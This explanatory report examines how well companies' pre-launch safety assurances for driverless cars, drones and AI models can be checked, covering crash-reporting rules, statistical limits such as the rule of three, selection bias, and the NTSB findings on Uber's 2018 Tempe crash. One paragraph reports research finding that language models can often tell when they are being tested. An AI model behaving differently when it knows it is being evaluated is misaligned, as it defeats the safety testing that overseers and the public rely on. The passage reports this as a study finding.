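# How Reliable Are Executives' Safety Assurances Before Autonomous Systems Launch?

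## What counts as a safety assurance, and how can it be checked?

Companies that build driverless cars, delivery drones and AI models usually tell the public that a product is safe before they release it, for example in an interview with the chief executive, a blog post or a permit hearing. Riders, neighbours and city officials often have little other information about its safety, because the system has not yet done the same job in public. Evidence accumulates later in crash reports, recalls, accident investigations, court records and the incidents that companies disclose themselves. Comparing the earlier statements with this evidence gives a rough measure of how reliable such statements are.

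A safety assurance is a public statement by a company or its leaders, made before a launch, that a system is or will be safe. A launch is the first public use of the system or a large step beyond it, such as expansion to a new city, the removal of the human driver, or a new model release. A company can launch many times, so a statement made years after its first ride still counts if another launch follows. A forecast that cars will drive themselves by next year counts only if the speaker adds that they will do so safely. Internal memos don't count because they aren't public.

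### Four types of assurance

An absolute claim, such as a robotaxi executive telling a city council "our cars are safe", contains no comparison or number. A single crash refutes the extreme form, "our cars will never crash". The ordinary form is harder to check because the speaker has named no level of safety and few listeners take "safe" to mean "incapable of crashing". US vehicle law offers an outside standard, since it requires a manufacturer to recall a vehicle whose defect poses an unreasonable risk to safety. The best evidence against an unqualified "it is safe" is a recall or an official finding about the same behaviour that the executive vouched for.

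A comparative claim sets the system against a stated alternative, as in "our cars crash less often than human drivers". No single crash can refute such a claim. Suppose a fleet has had 20 crashes in 10 million miles, or 2 per million, on streets where human drivers crash 4 times per million miles. The claim is true. If the fleet had driven only 4 million miles, the same 20 crashes would give a rate of 5 per million, and the claim would be false. Checking the claim requires a count of crashes, the exposure (here, miles driven) and a benchmark, which is the human rate on similar roads for crashes of similar severity. For rare events such as deaths, even a correctly calculated rate can leave the claim unsettled for a long time.

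Process claims describe work done before launch, such as "outside experts tested this model for three months". Neither a later accident nor a clean record shows whether such a claim is true. Even thorough tests, for instance, can miss a fault. Checking the claim requires documents and testimony, such as test logs, emails that investigators obtain, or the outside experts' own account of what the company let them do.

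A conditional promise ties the launch to a condition, such as "we will keep a safety driver in every car until the fleet has gone a million miles without an injury". The company breaks the promise if it launches with the condition unmet, even if no one gets hurt. Companies sometimes change a condition before it would hold them back. Announcing the change is more honest than ignoring the promise, but the original promise is still broken if the company then launches when the original condition would have barred it.

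Real statements often mix the types. "We have driven a million test miles and we are safer than a human" contains a process claim and a comparative claim, and the first can be true while the second is false.

### The official records

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety in the United States but does not approve cars before sale. It investigates suspected defects and can compel a recall, a formal notice that a vehicle has a safety defect and that the maker will repair it, often by a software update. Since 2021 it has also required certain companies, currently 106, to report crashes. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* covers automated driving systems, which aim to do all the driving within set limits, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a human must stay attentive. A company must report a qualifying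 crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) gives companies five days to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or struck a person such as a pedestrian or cyclist. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away, and most crashes with lesser damage go into a monthly report.

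The largest gap is mileage. Companies need not tell NHTSA how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the federal files alone can't be used to calculate crash rates. In April 2026, IIHS, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, asked the agency to require standardised mileage reports, but the agency kept its reporting order as it was. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning mechanism for defects that was not designed for "apples-to-apples" scorecards, and adds that the agency can ask for mileage when it investigates. That is a reasonable way to find defects quickly, but outsiders can check a company's comparative safety claims, which most need mileage data, only if the company chooses to publish its mileage. Only a few operators do (Jang, *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, 2026).

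The counts can also make a company that monitors its cars closely look worse than one that doesn't, because it learns of more crashes. A fleet operator with good data links learns of a crash almost immediately, while the maker of a privately owned car may never hear of it. Consumer Reports, the product-testing organisation, told NHTSA that Ford learned of one fatal crash from a social media post two weeks later, and of another from federal investigators after a month.

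Duplicates and trivial crashes also inflate the totals. Jang reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems to 2,450 distinct crashes by removing repeat versions, crashes off public roads and cases in which the system was not engaged. By Jang's criteria, only about a quarter of those crashes were plausibly serious enough for a police report, so comparing the raw federal count with police figures for human drivers would unfairly favor the humans. Counts of towed vehicles are also misleading, because fleet operators collect a car that cannot resume driving itself even when the damage is slight. The automated vehicle was the only one towed in 791 crashes, compared with 159 in which only the other party's vehicle was towed.

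Operators also write their own accounts of each crash. They named a police agency in the form's fixed fields for 512 crashes, but Jang found that the written narratives for at least 237 of these did not mention the police. Commenters have asked NHTSA for independent verification. The agency refused, saying that this would delay reports meant to arrive while evidence is fresh, and that it checks the filings against police reports, press coverage and consumer complaints.

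The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and determines their probable cause. It issues recommendations but cannot fine a company, order a recall or ground an aircraft. Its reports often give the fullest public account of a single accident, including staffing and internal procedures, so they are especially useful for testing process claims. Because the board chooses which road crashes to investigate, researchers cannot calculate a crash rate from its files.

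The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates delivery drones. It writes the flight rules, authorises commercial operators and can restrict or ground them. An accident file describes a single failed flight, but checking a comparative safety claim also requires the number of flights completed safely, which an observer may have to get from the operator.

California matters because so many driverless cars have operated there. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues permits for testing and for deployment, meaning public use, while the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) authorises passenger services. Until this year, the DMV's reporting rules were stricter for test vehicles than for deployed ones, which expose the public more. According to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), companies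 had to send the DMV crash reports only for test vehicles, although it received reports on deployed cars anyway and the federal order still applied. The DMV learned of cars stranded in traffic from social media and the news.

Rules the California DMV adopted in April 2026 extend crash reporting to every permit holder and add reporting of total miles, system failures and immobilised vehicles. Some provisions take effect in stages, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The department has also dropped its "disengagement" reports, which counted how often a test car's automation shut off or a driver took over. It did so because the counts included precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. A low disengagement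 count is therefore weak support for an older safety assurance.

The CPUC has long collected passenger-service mileage, but its data also have gaps. CPUC's *AV Program Quarterly Reporting*, last updated in April 2024, lists reports in which Waymo and Cruise, then the two deployed operators, redacted fields they considered confidential. It also lists corrections, including one to a Waymo report that had overcounted citations and collisions. In November 2024 the commission demanded more detail on incidents and stoppages, and CPUC (2024) announced that operators would have to report any collision within one day.

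AI models have no equivalent public record. Bad advice from a chatbot does not lead to a police report the way a car crash can, and developers do not have to publish the number of conversations, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. California has begun to require the largest developers to report the most serious incidents, but those reports alone do not provide a rate. Researchers instead rely on collections such as the AI Incident Database, which draws on press reports.

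*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested that method, counting incidents from press reports, on self-driving cars, where official figures exist for comparison. From 2019 to early 2025, the database held at most four self-driving incidents in any month, while the California DMV recorded up to 22 collisions a month. The correlation between the two counts was only 0.123, where 1 is perfect agreement, and allowing for late press coverage hardly improved it. Between late 2020 and late 2024, the monthly count in the database stayed flat while incidents per million miles declined, though not by enough to rule out chance. Since press-based counts perform this badly even for cars, which crash in public, there is little reason to trust them as a measure of harm from private conversations.

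### Allegations, investigations and findings

A crash report under the federal order does not establish fault. Companies must file when they hear of an alleged crash, even if they have not verified the facts or dispute them, and often another driver hit the automated car. An open NHTSA investigation shows only that the agency has a question. A legal complaint gives one side's account, and a settlement usually ends the case before anyone rules on it.

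A regulator finding is a conclusion by an official body, and it carries far more weight. A recall comes close to a finding, though companies sometimes file one while disputing the regulator's reasoning. In October 2021, a test car from Pony.ai, a driverless-car developer, hit a road divider and a sign in California. The DMV withdrew the company's driverless permit, and NHTSA opened an investigation, which traced the crash to tiny rounding errors that could make the software misjudge the car's location and shut down. Pony.ai recalled three vehicles. It had corrected the code straight after the crash, and NHTSA accepted the remedy as sufficient. Before the investigation ended, an observer could have said only that a car had crashed and that two agencies were concerned.

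### Four verdicts

Each assurance receives one of four verdicts, on its wording at the time the company gave it:

- Held up: the record was complete enough and long enough to expose a failure, and it shows none.
- Failed: a regulator finding, a court ruling, the company's own admission or adequate data contradicts the assurance.
- Mixed: part of the assurance proved true and part false, or it held on one fair measure and failed on another.
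- Cannot be tested: the words name no outcome that anyone could check, or nobody has published the records needed to check it.

An unproven allegation or the opening of an investigation is not enough to rate an assurance "failed". A lack of reported problems is not enough to rate it "held up" either, because a company that has few known crashes and publishes no mileage may be running a very safe fleet or a very small one. "Cannot be tested" is a judgement about the evidence, and the system may still be perfectly safe.

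### Traps in compiling a track record

Safety assurances that proved wrong are easier to find than those that proved right. After a fatal crash, reporters look up what the chief executive promised, but they rarely write about a promise that was followed by a year without accidents. A list compiled from accident news will therefore make executives look less reliable than they are. It is better to start with a list of launches, collect what each company said beforehand, and only then look up the outcomes.

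Hindsight also makes vague assurances seem more specific than they were. "We are confident in our safety systems" commits the speaker to almost nothing, but it reads like a broken promise after a death and a correct prediction after a million uneventful trips. Evaluators can limit this distortion by deciding what would refute the statement before they look at the outcome, though anyone who already knows the outcome will find that hard to do honestly.

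Companies that close or are bought stop reporting. Voyage disappears from the CPUC's lists after January 2021, and Argo AI after August 2022. The California State Assembly counts 36 companies with a California permit to test with a driver, down from a peak of 58. If the weakest developers left because their systems were unsafe, the survivors' record overstates how reliable the industry's assurances were. But many left for other reasons. Cruise bought Voyage, and Argo AI closed when Ford and Volkswagen stopped funding it, so the size of the bias is unknown. A short, clean record that ends in a closure usually belongs under "cannot be tested".

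Official records list incidents but not the assurances that preceded them. When a commenter raised misleading marketing of driver assistance in 2026, NHTSA replied that marketing was outside the scope of the proceeding. California's new rules come closest to creating a record of assurances, since they require a manufacturer to prepare a "safety case", a structured argument that its vehicles and operations are safe, and describe it to the DMV. But the rules cover one industry in one state, and what a company tells its regulator may differ from what its chief executive tells the public. It is unclear whether anyone outside government keeps a systematic register of assurances across cars, drones and AI models. Without one, any percentage of "assurances kept" depends heavily on who compiled the list and where they looked.

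## How much can a company know about safety on launch day?

When a company launches a driverless car, most of what it knows about the car's safety comes from test driving and simulation. Test driving soon reveals whether the car clips kerbs or brakes for no reason, but it reveals little about how often the car will kill someone, because fatal crashes are rare even with human drivers. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A car that matched this rate would get through a million test miles without a death 99% of the time, and a car ten times as dangerous would still do so 90% of the time. A company whose car has driven a million miles without a death therefore can't tell from that record which of the two it has built.

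### The rule of three

Statisticians use the rule of three to judge a clean record. If an event has not happened in n miles, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/n per mile.

The derivation takes a few lines. Let p be the chance of the event in any one mile, and assume that it is the same for every mile and that the miles are independent. The chance of n miles with no event is then (1 − p)^n. As p grows, a clean record becomes harder to explain by luck. By convention, statisticians draw the line where luck would produce it only 5% of the time:

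(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So n × p ≈ 3, and p ≈ 3/n.

Doctors use the same rule for side effects. If none of 1,500 patients in a drug trial suffers a given reaction, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 500. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical evidence, recommends the rule for interpreting statements such as "no serious adverse effects were seen", and advises reviewers to check how thoroughly researchers looked for such effects. The 95% figure means that if the true rate were above the bound, a record this clean would occur less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the system is safe, which depends on what else is known about the system.

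Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a report for the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Dividing 3 by the human death rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles gives about 275 million miles. A fleet would have to drive that far without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is no deadlier than human drivers. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Waymo opened its commercial taxi service in December 2018. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver and had been involved in fatal crashes.

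The 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes no deaths. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over that distance, so it would pass the test only 5% of the time. A fleet twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths and pass 22% of the time. Because even safe fleets would usually fail this test, Kalra and Paddock also calculated the miles needed when deaths occur. Estimating a death rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, since the relative error shrinks only with the square root of the count. At the human rate, 96 deaths correspond to 8.8 billion miles. An 80% chance of showing that a fleet is 20% safer than human drivers requires about 11 billion miles, and a 5% improvement requires 215 billion. Even a fleet that halved the death rate would need more than a billion miles to demonstrate the improvement.

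The fatality rate for human drivers also changes. It fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, partly because cars became better at protecting the people inside them. A driverless car that is as safe as human drivers in one decade may therefore not be as safe as them in the next.

### What a million miles can show

A company needs far fewer miles to assess how safe its system is on common events than on rare ones. The table below applies the rule of three to Waymo's published human benchmarks for surface streets in the five cities where it operates at scale. The figure for deaths is Kalra and Paddock's national one, which covers all roads, so it is only roughly comparable with the others.

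| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Chance that a system exactly as safe as humans has none in a million miles | Event-free miles needed to show "no worse than humans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash with any reported injury | 3.77 | 2% | 0.8 million |
| Crash with an airbag deployment | 1.61 | 20% | 1.9 million |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 0.21 | 81% | 14 million |
| Death | 0.0109 | 99% | 275 million |

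If a system drives a million miles without an injury crash, that is good evidence that it causes no more injury crashes than human drivers do. But driving that far without a serious injury is almost no evidence about its rate of serious injuries, because a system only as safe as human drivers would do the same four times out of five.

Few fleets have a perfect record, though, and a handful of crashes makes it harder to tell how a fleet compares with human drivers. Google's test cars, the forerunners of Waymo's, drove about 1.3 million miles between 2009 and 2015 and had 11 crashes, most of them trivial. Blanco and colleagues, whose analysis Kalra and Paddock cite, found that the cars might have fewer crashes involving only property damage than human drivers do, but could draw no conclusion about injuries or deaths. According to *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their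 Effect on Safety* (2025), Waymo's first 7 million driverless miles supported claims about minor crashes in some cities but were still too few for claims about fatal ones.

A company might estimate how many deaths its system will cause from its minor crashes, which are more common. Half as many minor crashes as human drivers would imply half as many deaths only if the ratio of fatal to minor crashes were about the same for both. That ratio may differ for a system that never gets drunk or tired but can misread a scene in ways no person would.

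The choice of benchmark matters almost as much as the mileage. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. A system that only matched local drivers would have about a 1 in 800 chance of driving its first million miles without an injury crash in San Francisco, and a 1 in 7 chance in Phoenix. These benchmarks are partly estimates, because Waymo raises the human rates on the assumption that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. It acknowledges that the true share may vary by city. The combined benchmark also changes as Waymo's driving changes, and fell from 3.91 in its figures through March 2026 to 3.77 three months later.

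### Knowledge from before the road test

Kalra and Paddock's method uses only the number of miles the car has driven and the number of deaths. The company also knows about the car's engineering. Its engineers designed the car, tested its parts and probably gave it a backup system that can bring it to a stop. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) describes a method called conservative Bayesian inference, which includes this knowledge without giving it too much weight.

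Bayesian inference starts with a "prior", a statement of how likely each possible death rate is before the road test, and updates it as miles accumulate. An assessor must normally assign a probability to every possible rate. Few people can justify that much detail, and with no deaths to learn from, the details they invent can determine the result. Zhao and colleagues ask the assessor only for a level of confidence that the car already meets some engineering goal, and for the lowest death rate any car could have, which is above zero because a tyre can burst however good the software is. Many priors fit those two statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least confidence in the safety claim.

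Suppose an assessor is 90% confident, before any road test, that a car meets its goal of being 100 times safer than human drivers. Under the least favourable prior, there is a 90% chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10% chance that it is very slightly worse than a human driver, so the odds that it is at least as safe as a human start at 9 to 1. Reaching 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the road test has to multiply the odds by about 2.1. A car at the goal would have a 99% chance of driving 69 million miles without a death, compared with 47% for a car at the human level. Dividing 99 by 47 gives 2.1, so 69 million fatality-free miles are enough, a quarter of RAND's figure.

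An assessor who starts with only 10% confidence that the car is safe has starting odds of 1 to 9. To reach 95% confidence, the assessor needs evidence that multiplies those odds by 171, which takes 476 million road miles. By the same formula, an assessor who starts at about 50% needs roughly RAND's 275 million miles, and one who starts at 95% needs none.

In that last case, the method can cut the mileage by three quarters, but only for someone with good reason to be 90% sure, before a new kind of car has driven in traffic, that it is 100 times safer than a human driver. Zhao and colleagues suggest that such confidence could come from simulation, from formal checks on a simple backup system that doesn't rely on machine learning, and from the proportion of earlier systems passing similar checks that turned out to be free of dangerous faults. A young industry has few earlier systems to count.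 The public usually can't inspect the engineering evidence, so it has to trust the initial estimate of the company whose safety claim is in question. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a December 2025 post to a mailing list for safety engineers, a co-author of the method wrote that confidence after safe driving depends heavily on the confidence that came before it, and that companies still claim great safety on "seriously inadequate amounts of evidence".

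A death greatly increases the number of miles needed to support a safety claim. To claim a rate of about 0.4 deaths per 100 million miles after one death, an assessor with 90% prior confidence would need 3.9 billion miles under the conservative method, compared with about 1 billion under standard Bayesian priors. The conservative method requires more miles because its least favourable prior now assumes that a car that met the goal would almost never kill anyone, so a single death is strong evidence that the car did not meet it.

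### Why advertised estimates run high

Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a new system is exactly as safe. The system will average four in its first million miles, but the actual number will vary by chance. The Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare independent events, gives a 1.8% chance of no crashes, 7.3% of one and 14.7% of two. So there is about a 24% chance that a system no safer than human drivers will have two or fewer injury crashes in its first million miles, and its maker could then truthfully advertise "at least 50% fewer injury crashes than human drivers". Cruise published a comparison with human drivers after its first million driverless miles.

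If ten companies had such systems, on average two or three of them would get a result this good. If those companies launched and advertised their results while the others kept testing, the advertised reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would average about 62%, even though the true reduction was zero for all ten systems.

Nobody in this example has lied or miscounted. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the problem arises whenever people choose among options by their estimated value. Even if each estimate is unbiased, the chosen option tends to be worth less than estimated, because a high estimate is more likely than a low one to be too high. In their simplest illustration, reproduced on the reference page *Optimizer’s curse*, three options are each worth exactly zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of one. The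 highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. A statistician's blog post, *The optimizer’s curse* (2026), stresses that the decision may be sound and that only its estimated value is too high. Contractors know a similar problem as the winner's curse, where the firm that bids lowest for a job is often the one that most underestimated its cost.

A single company can produce the same effect. It can choose among several cities, several types of crash and many possible cut-off dates. If a human-level system drives a million miles in each of five cities, the chance that at least one city shows "50% fewer" crashes is about 74%. The company also chooses its launch date, and it is more likely to launch after a good quarter than a bad one.

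The bias from picking favourable results shrinks as a system drives more miles. Over 10 million miles, a human-level system has about a 1 in 2,700 chance of recording half the expected number of injury crashes by luck. The bias also matters less when systems differ widely, because a good result is then more likely to come from a good system. A company can remove much of the bias by choosing its measures in advance and publishing the results on a fixed schedule, whatever they are. Smith and Winkler recommend pulling each estimate back towards what one would have expected before seeing the data. But an outsider who sees only the published results can't tell how many others the company looked at first. They therefore can't easily judge how large the correction should be, and the correction is largest in the first few million miles.

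### New software, new streets and simulated miles

All these calculations assume that the car and its surroundings stay the same, but both change. Companies update their software throughout testing and after launch. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, argue that changing a single line of the code that plans the car's actions means the mileage count must restart from zero, because nobody can know whether the change introduced a fault. The three worked at Mobileye, which makes driving technology, and were proposing a rival approach based on formal rules of safe driving, so they had a reason to stress the weaknesses of mileage as evidence. Their standard is also too strict. Many updates correct known faults, and discarding 100 million miles because of one repair would waste useful evidence.

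Zhao and colleagues propose a compromise in which old miles count in proportion to the assessor's confidence that the new version is no worse. The car that reached 95% confidence with 69 million fatality-free miles needs no further miles if the assessor is certain that the update did no harm. At 99% certainty, it needs another 19 million without a death. At 80%, it needs 170 million, far more than the original car did, because the assessor in this example has direct engineering evidence about the old version and only a belief about how the new one compares. The same calculation applies to a move from one city to another. In either case, a small doubt about whether the old evidence carries over can require more miles than all the testing so far.

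Headline mileage hides this problem because it combines all cities and software versions. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a paper on pricing insurance for driverless cars, sorted 648 Waymo crashes from June 2025 to April 2026 by city and software version. The fleet drove an estimated 116 million miles during that period. If those miles were split evenly among four cities and three versions, each version would have driven less than 10 million miles in each city. That is plenty for comparing injury crashes but far too little for comparing deaths.

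Safety results from one set of conditions may not hold in another. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports that Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% below it in San Francisco. Waymo notes that its current cities get no significant snow, so neither its own figures nor the human benchmarks cover snowy roads. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues also point out that a company can accumulate "low value" test miles on empty roads, where no other driver challenges the car.

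A company can't always keep its cars within the conditions it tested for, and safe driving on city streets doesn't measure the risk of a car ending up on a freeway by mistake. In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo car that was not qualified for freeways onto US 101 near the Golden Gate Bridge, according to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026). The car stopped in the right-hand lane, where there was no shoulder. Four vehicles got around it safely, but after more than two minutes an SUV swerved to pass it and hit a pickup truck. The truck went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet to the road below, and two people in it complained of back pain.

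Companies have looked for faster evidence in disengagements, the takeovers that California no longer tracks. These are far more common than crashes, so a trend shows up sooner. But Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) warn in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* that as the automation improves, safety drivers may trust it too much and fail to step in when they should, which would reduce takeovers without making the vehicles safer.

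Simulation lets a company test its software over far more miles than its cars can drive on real roads. By 2020, Waymo had driven more than 10 billion simulated miles, about 500 times its real total. Simulation is a good way to find faults and to replay a dangerous scene in many variations. It is much weaker as proof of a very low crash rate, because someone first has to show that the simulator is accurate about very rare events. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that this is as hard as testing the car. For example, a simulator might predict the crash rate of one version of the software perfectly. Engineers then change the software, and once in 100 million times the new version does something odd that confuses the drivers around it. If the simulated drivers don't react as real people would, the simulator will miss the resulting crashes.

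Simulated miles are still useful. In Zhao and colleagues' scheme, they raise the prior confidence that the car is safe, which can greatly reduce the number of real miles needed. Kalra and Paddock also recommend simulation, along with small pilot services that let a company and its regulator learn while exposing few people to risk. They still expect some uncertainty to remain on launch day whatever the company does. After all this work, an executive can honestly say that the car has few minor crashes and that the engineers have good reasons to expect few deaths, but the claim that it will kill fewer people than human drivers do is a forecast.

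### AI models have no mile

The same calculation applies to AI models, but with larger numbers. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test prompts and gets no dangerous answers. By the rule of three, the true rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 dangerous answers over a billion requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how a model can behave well in a small trial and still give out dangerous information once it handles billions of requests.

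They also found a partial solution. For each test prompt, they estimated the probability, however small, that the model would produce the harmful behaviour. The highest probability in a batch rises predictably as the batch grows, so they could extend the trend to larger batches than they had run. Their forecasts worked for up to 1,000 times as many queries as they had tested, for behaviours including help with dangerous chemical synthesis. At that ratio, a test of 10,000 prompts could support forecasts for 10 million queries, which is still well short of a billion.

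Developers also don't agree on what to count. Cars have an obvious unit of exposure, the mile, but a chatbot's exposure could be measured in messages, conversations, users or hours, and the choice changes how safe the product sounds. Suppose a model gives one harmful answer per 100,000 messages. If a conversation has 20 messages, that is one in 5,000 conversations. If a typical user has 200 conversations a year, about 4% of users will receive a harmful answer in a year. A company can choose which of these three figures to report. For software agents that work unattended for hours, a single "task" may contain thousands of actions.

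Dangerous advice also has no natural human benchmark. Police forces have counted car crashes for decades, but nobody knows how often friends, search engines or strangers on the internet give dangerous advice. The rule of three also assumes that the test resembles real use. Test miles on public roads at least include real traffic, but a developer has to guess what people will ask, and some users will work hard to get past the safeguards.

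Needham and colleagues found in 2025 that large language models can often tell when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test may not carry over to ordinary use. A car's software has no comparable way to recognise a test drive and drive more carefully. One response, used in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), is to make the test look as much like real use as possible. As with any simulator, the developer must still know how closely the imitation matches real use, in this case what users will do with a model they haven't yet tried.

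## How did the safety claims of Uber and Cruise compare with what investigators found?

Investigators have examined two driverless-car companies in unusual detail, each because of a single crash. A test car belonging to the ride-hailing company Uber killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. A driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, which General Motors (GM) controlled, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023 and dragged her about 20 feet. Uber's main assurance had been that a person would monitor every car, so we can check it by looking at how Uber supervised those people. Cruise had published the percentages by which it said its cars outperformed human drivers.

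### Uber's promise of a human monitor

Uber began carrying passengers in self-driving Volvos in San Francisco in December 2016 without the state's testing permit. Anthony Levandowski, who ran the programme, argued that the permit rules covered only cars that could drive without a person monitoring them, and that Uber's cars weren't ready for that. In making this legal argument, he was also making a claim about Uber's safety process, that someone would be monitoring the cars. Uber also said that self-driving cars would eventually save many lives. Nobody can test that forecast on Uber's own cars, because the company agreed in 2020 to sell its self-driving business to Aurora, another developer.

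On launch day, a taxi's dashboard camera filmed one of Uber's Volvos going through a red light. Uber blamed human error and said it had suspended the driver. In February 2017 the New York Times, citing two unnamed employees and internal documents, reported that the car had been driving itself and that Uber's software had failed to recognise six traffic lights in the area. If that is right, the software and the human monitor both failed, and Uber publicly disclosed only the human's failure. The internal documents make this stronger than a bare allegation, but without a regulator's finding or the car's own logs, Uber's claim of human error belongs under "cannot be tested".

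California revoked the registrations of Uber's test cars a week after the launch, and Uber sent the cars to Arizona, which did not require companies to apply before testing. Arizona's rules required only that someone, inside the car or elsewhere, could direct the vehicle if necessary.

At first, Uber's cars carried two people, one ready to take the wheel and one to record anything unusual on a laptop. In autumn 2017 Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It told investigators that a new tablet had made the recording simpler, and that having one person per car let it run more cars. Other companies, including Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

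On 13 March 2018, five days before the fatal crash in Tempe, an Uber operations manager named Robbie Miller emailed senior colleagues to warn that the test fleet had been damaging a car nearly every other day in February. He wrote that the usual cause was poor behaviour by the operator or the technology. The Information, a technology news site, published the warning that December. Investigators later counted only 37 crashes and incidents in self-driving mode over about 18 months, and in 33 of those another vehicle had hit Uber's. Miller was probably counting more, such as minor scrapes or damage during manual driving. His email shows that a manager had complained specifically about operators and software before the crash, though it doesn't explain the crash itself.

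### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a wide road at night, away from any crosswalk, when the Uber car approached at about 45 miles per hour. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. Even with the software's limits on braking, a car at that speed could have stopped in roughly 140 feet.

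The software failed to brake because it did not predict that she would cross. It classified her as a vehicle, then an unknown object, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. Each time the label changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane. It treated her either as standing still or as travelling along the next lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact.

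By then, the car could have avoided her only by braking harder than the software allowed. In that situation, Uber's design suppressed braking for one second while the system checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to take over. Uber said it had added the delay because false alarms could make the car brake or swerve violently. No alert sounded when the second began. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if doing so could still prevent the collision altogether. Because it was too late for that, the system sounded an alert and began to slow the car gently, 0.2 seconds before impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

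Uber's self-driving system switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever it was driving. Both companies said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles per hour in the other three. Volvo was testing its own product and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the result probably overstates the system's performance, but it suggests that Uber had removed a useful safeguard.

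That left the operator, whose phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and up one second before it. She told investigators that she had been attending to the tablet, but its records show no interaction. In a police test at the site four nights later, an officer could see a colleague dressed similarly to Herzberg from 637 feet, more than nine seconds away at 45 miles per hour. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or reduce the force of the impact.

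The National Transportation Safety Board named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It said Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and a failure to address "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. It traced all three to Uber's inadequate safety culture. The board also listed Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's crossing the road while impaired by drugs as contributing factors.

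Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. A camera in each car recorded the operator, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule and dismissed nine. So Uber knew that operators were using phones when it removed the second person from the car. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed a recording of the Tempe operator, who had driven the route 73 times in self-driving mode.

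Pedestrians in mid-road were common enough that Uber did not need hundreds of millions of miles of driving to discover them. Its operators told investigators that they routinely met jaywalkers, and Uber used motorised dummies to train them for such encounters. Its cars had driven the 11-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. Uber had the information it needed to see the gap in its software, and it relied on the operator to compensate for it.

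The assurance that a person would monitor every car therefore failed. The NTSB found that Uber had the means to check on its operators but rarely used them, so this conclusion does not rest only on one employee's inattention.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash. When it resumed nine months later, it put two people in each car, added a camera system that chimed when the driver looked away, left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also limited testing to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at 25 miles per hour. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided Herzberg. The NTSB accepted that the changes had begun to address the deficiencies.

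### Cruise's percentages

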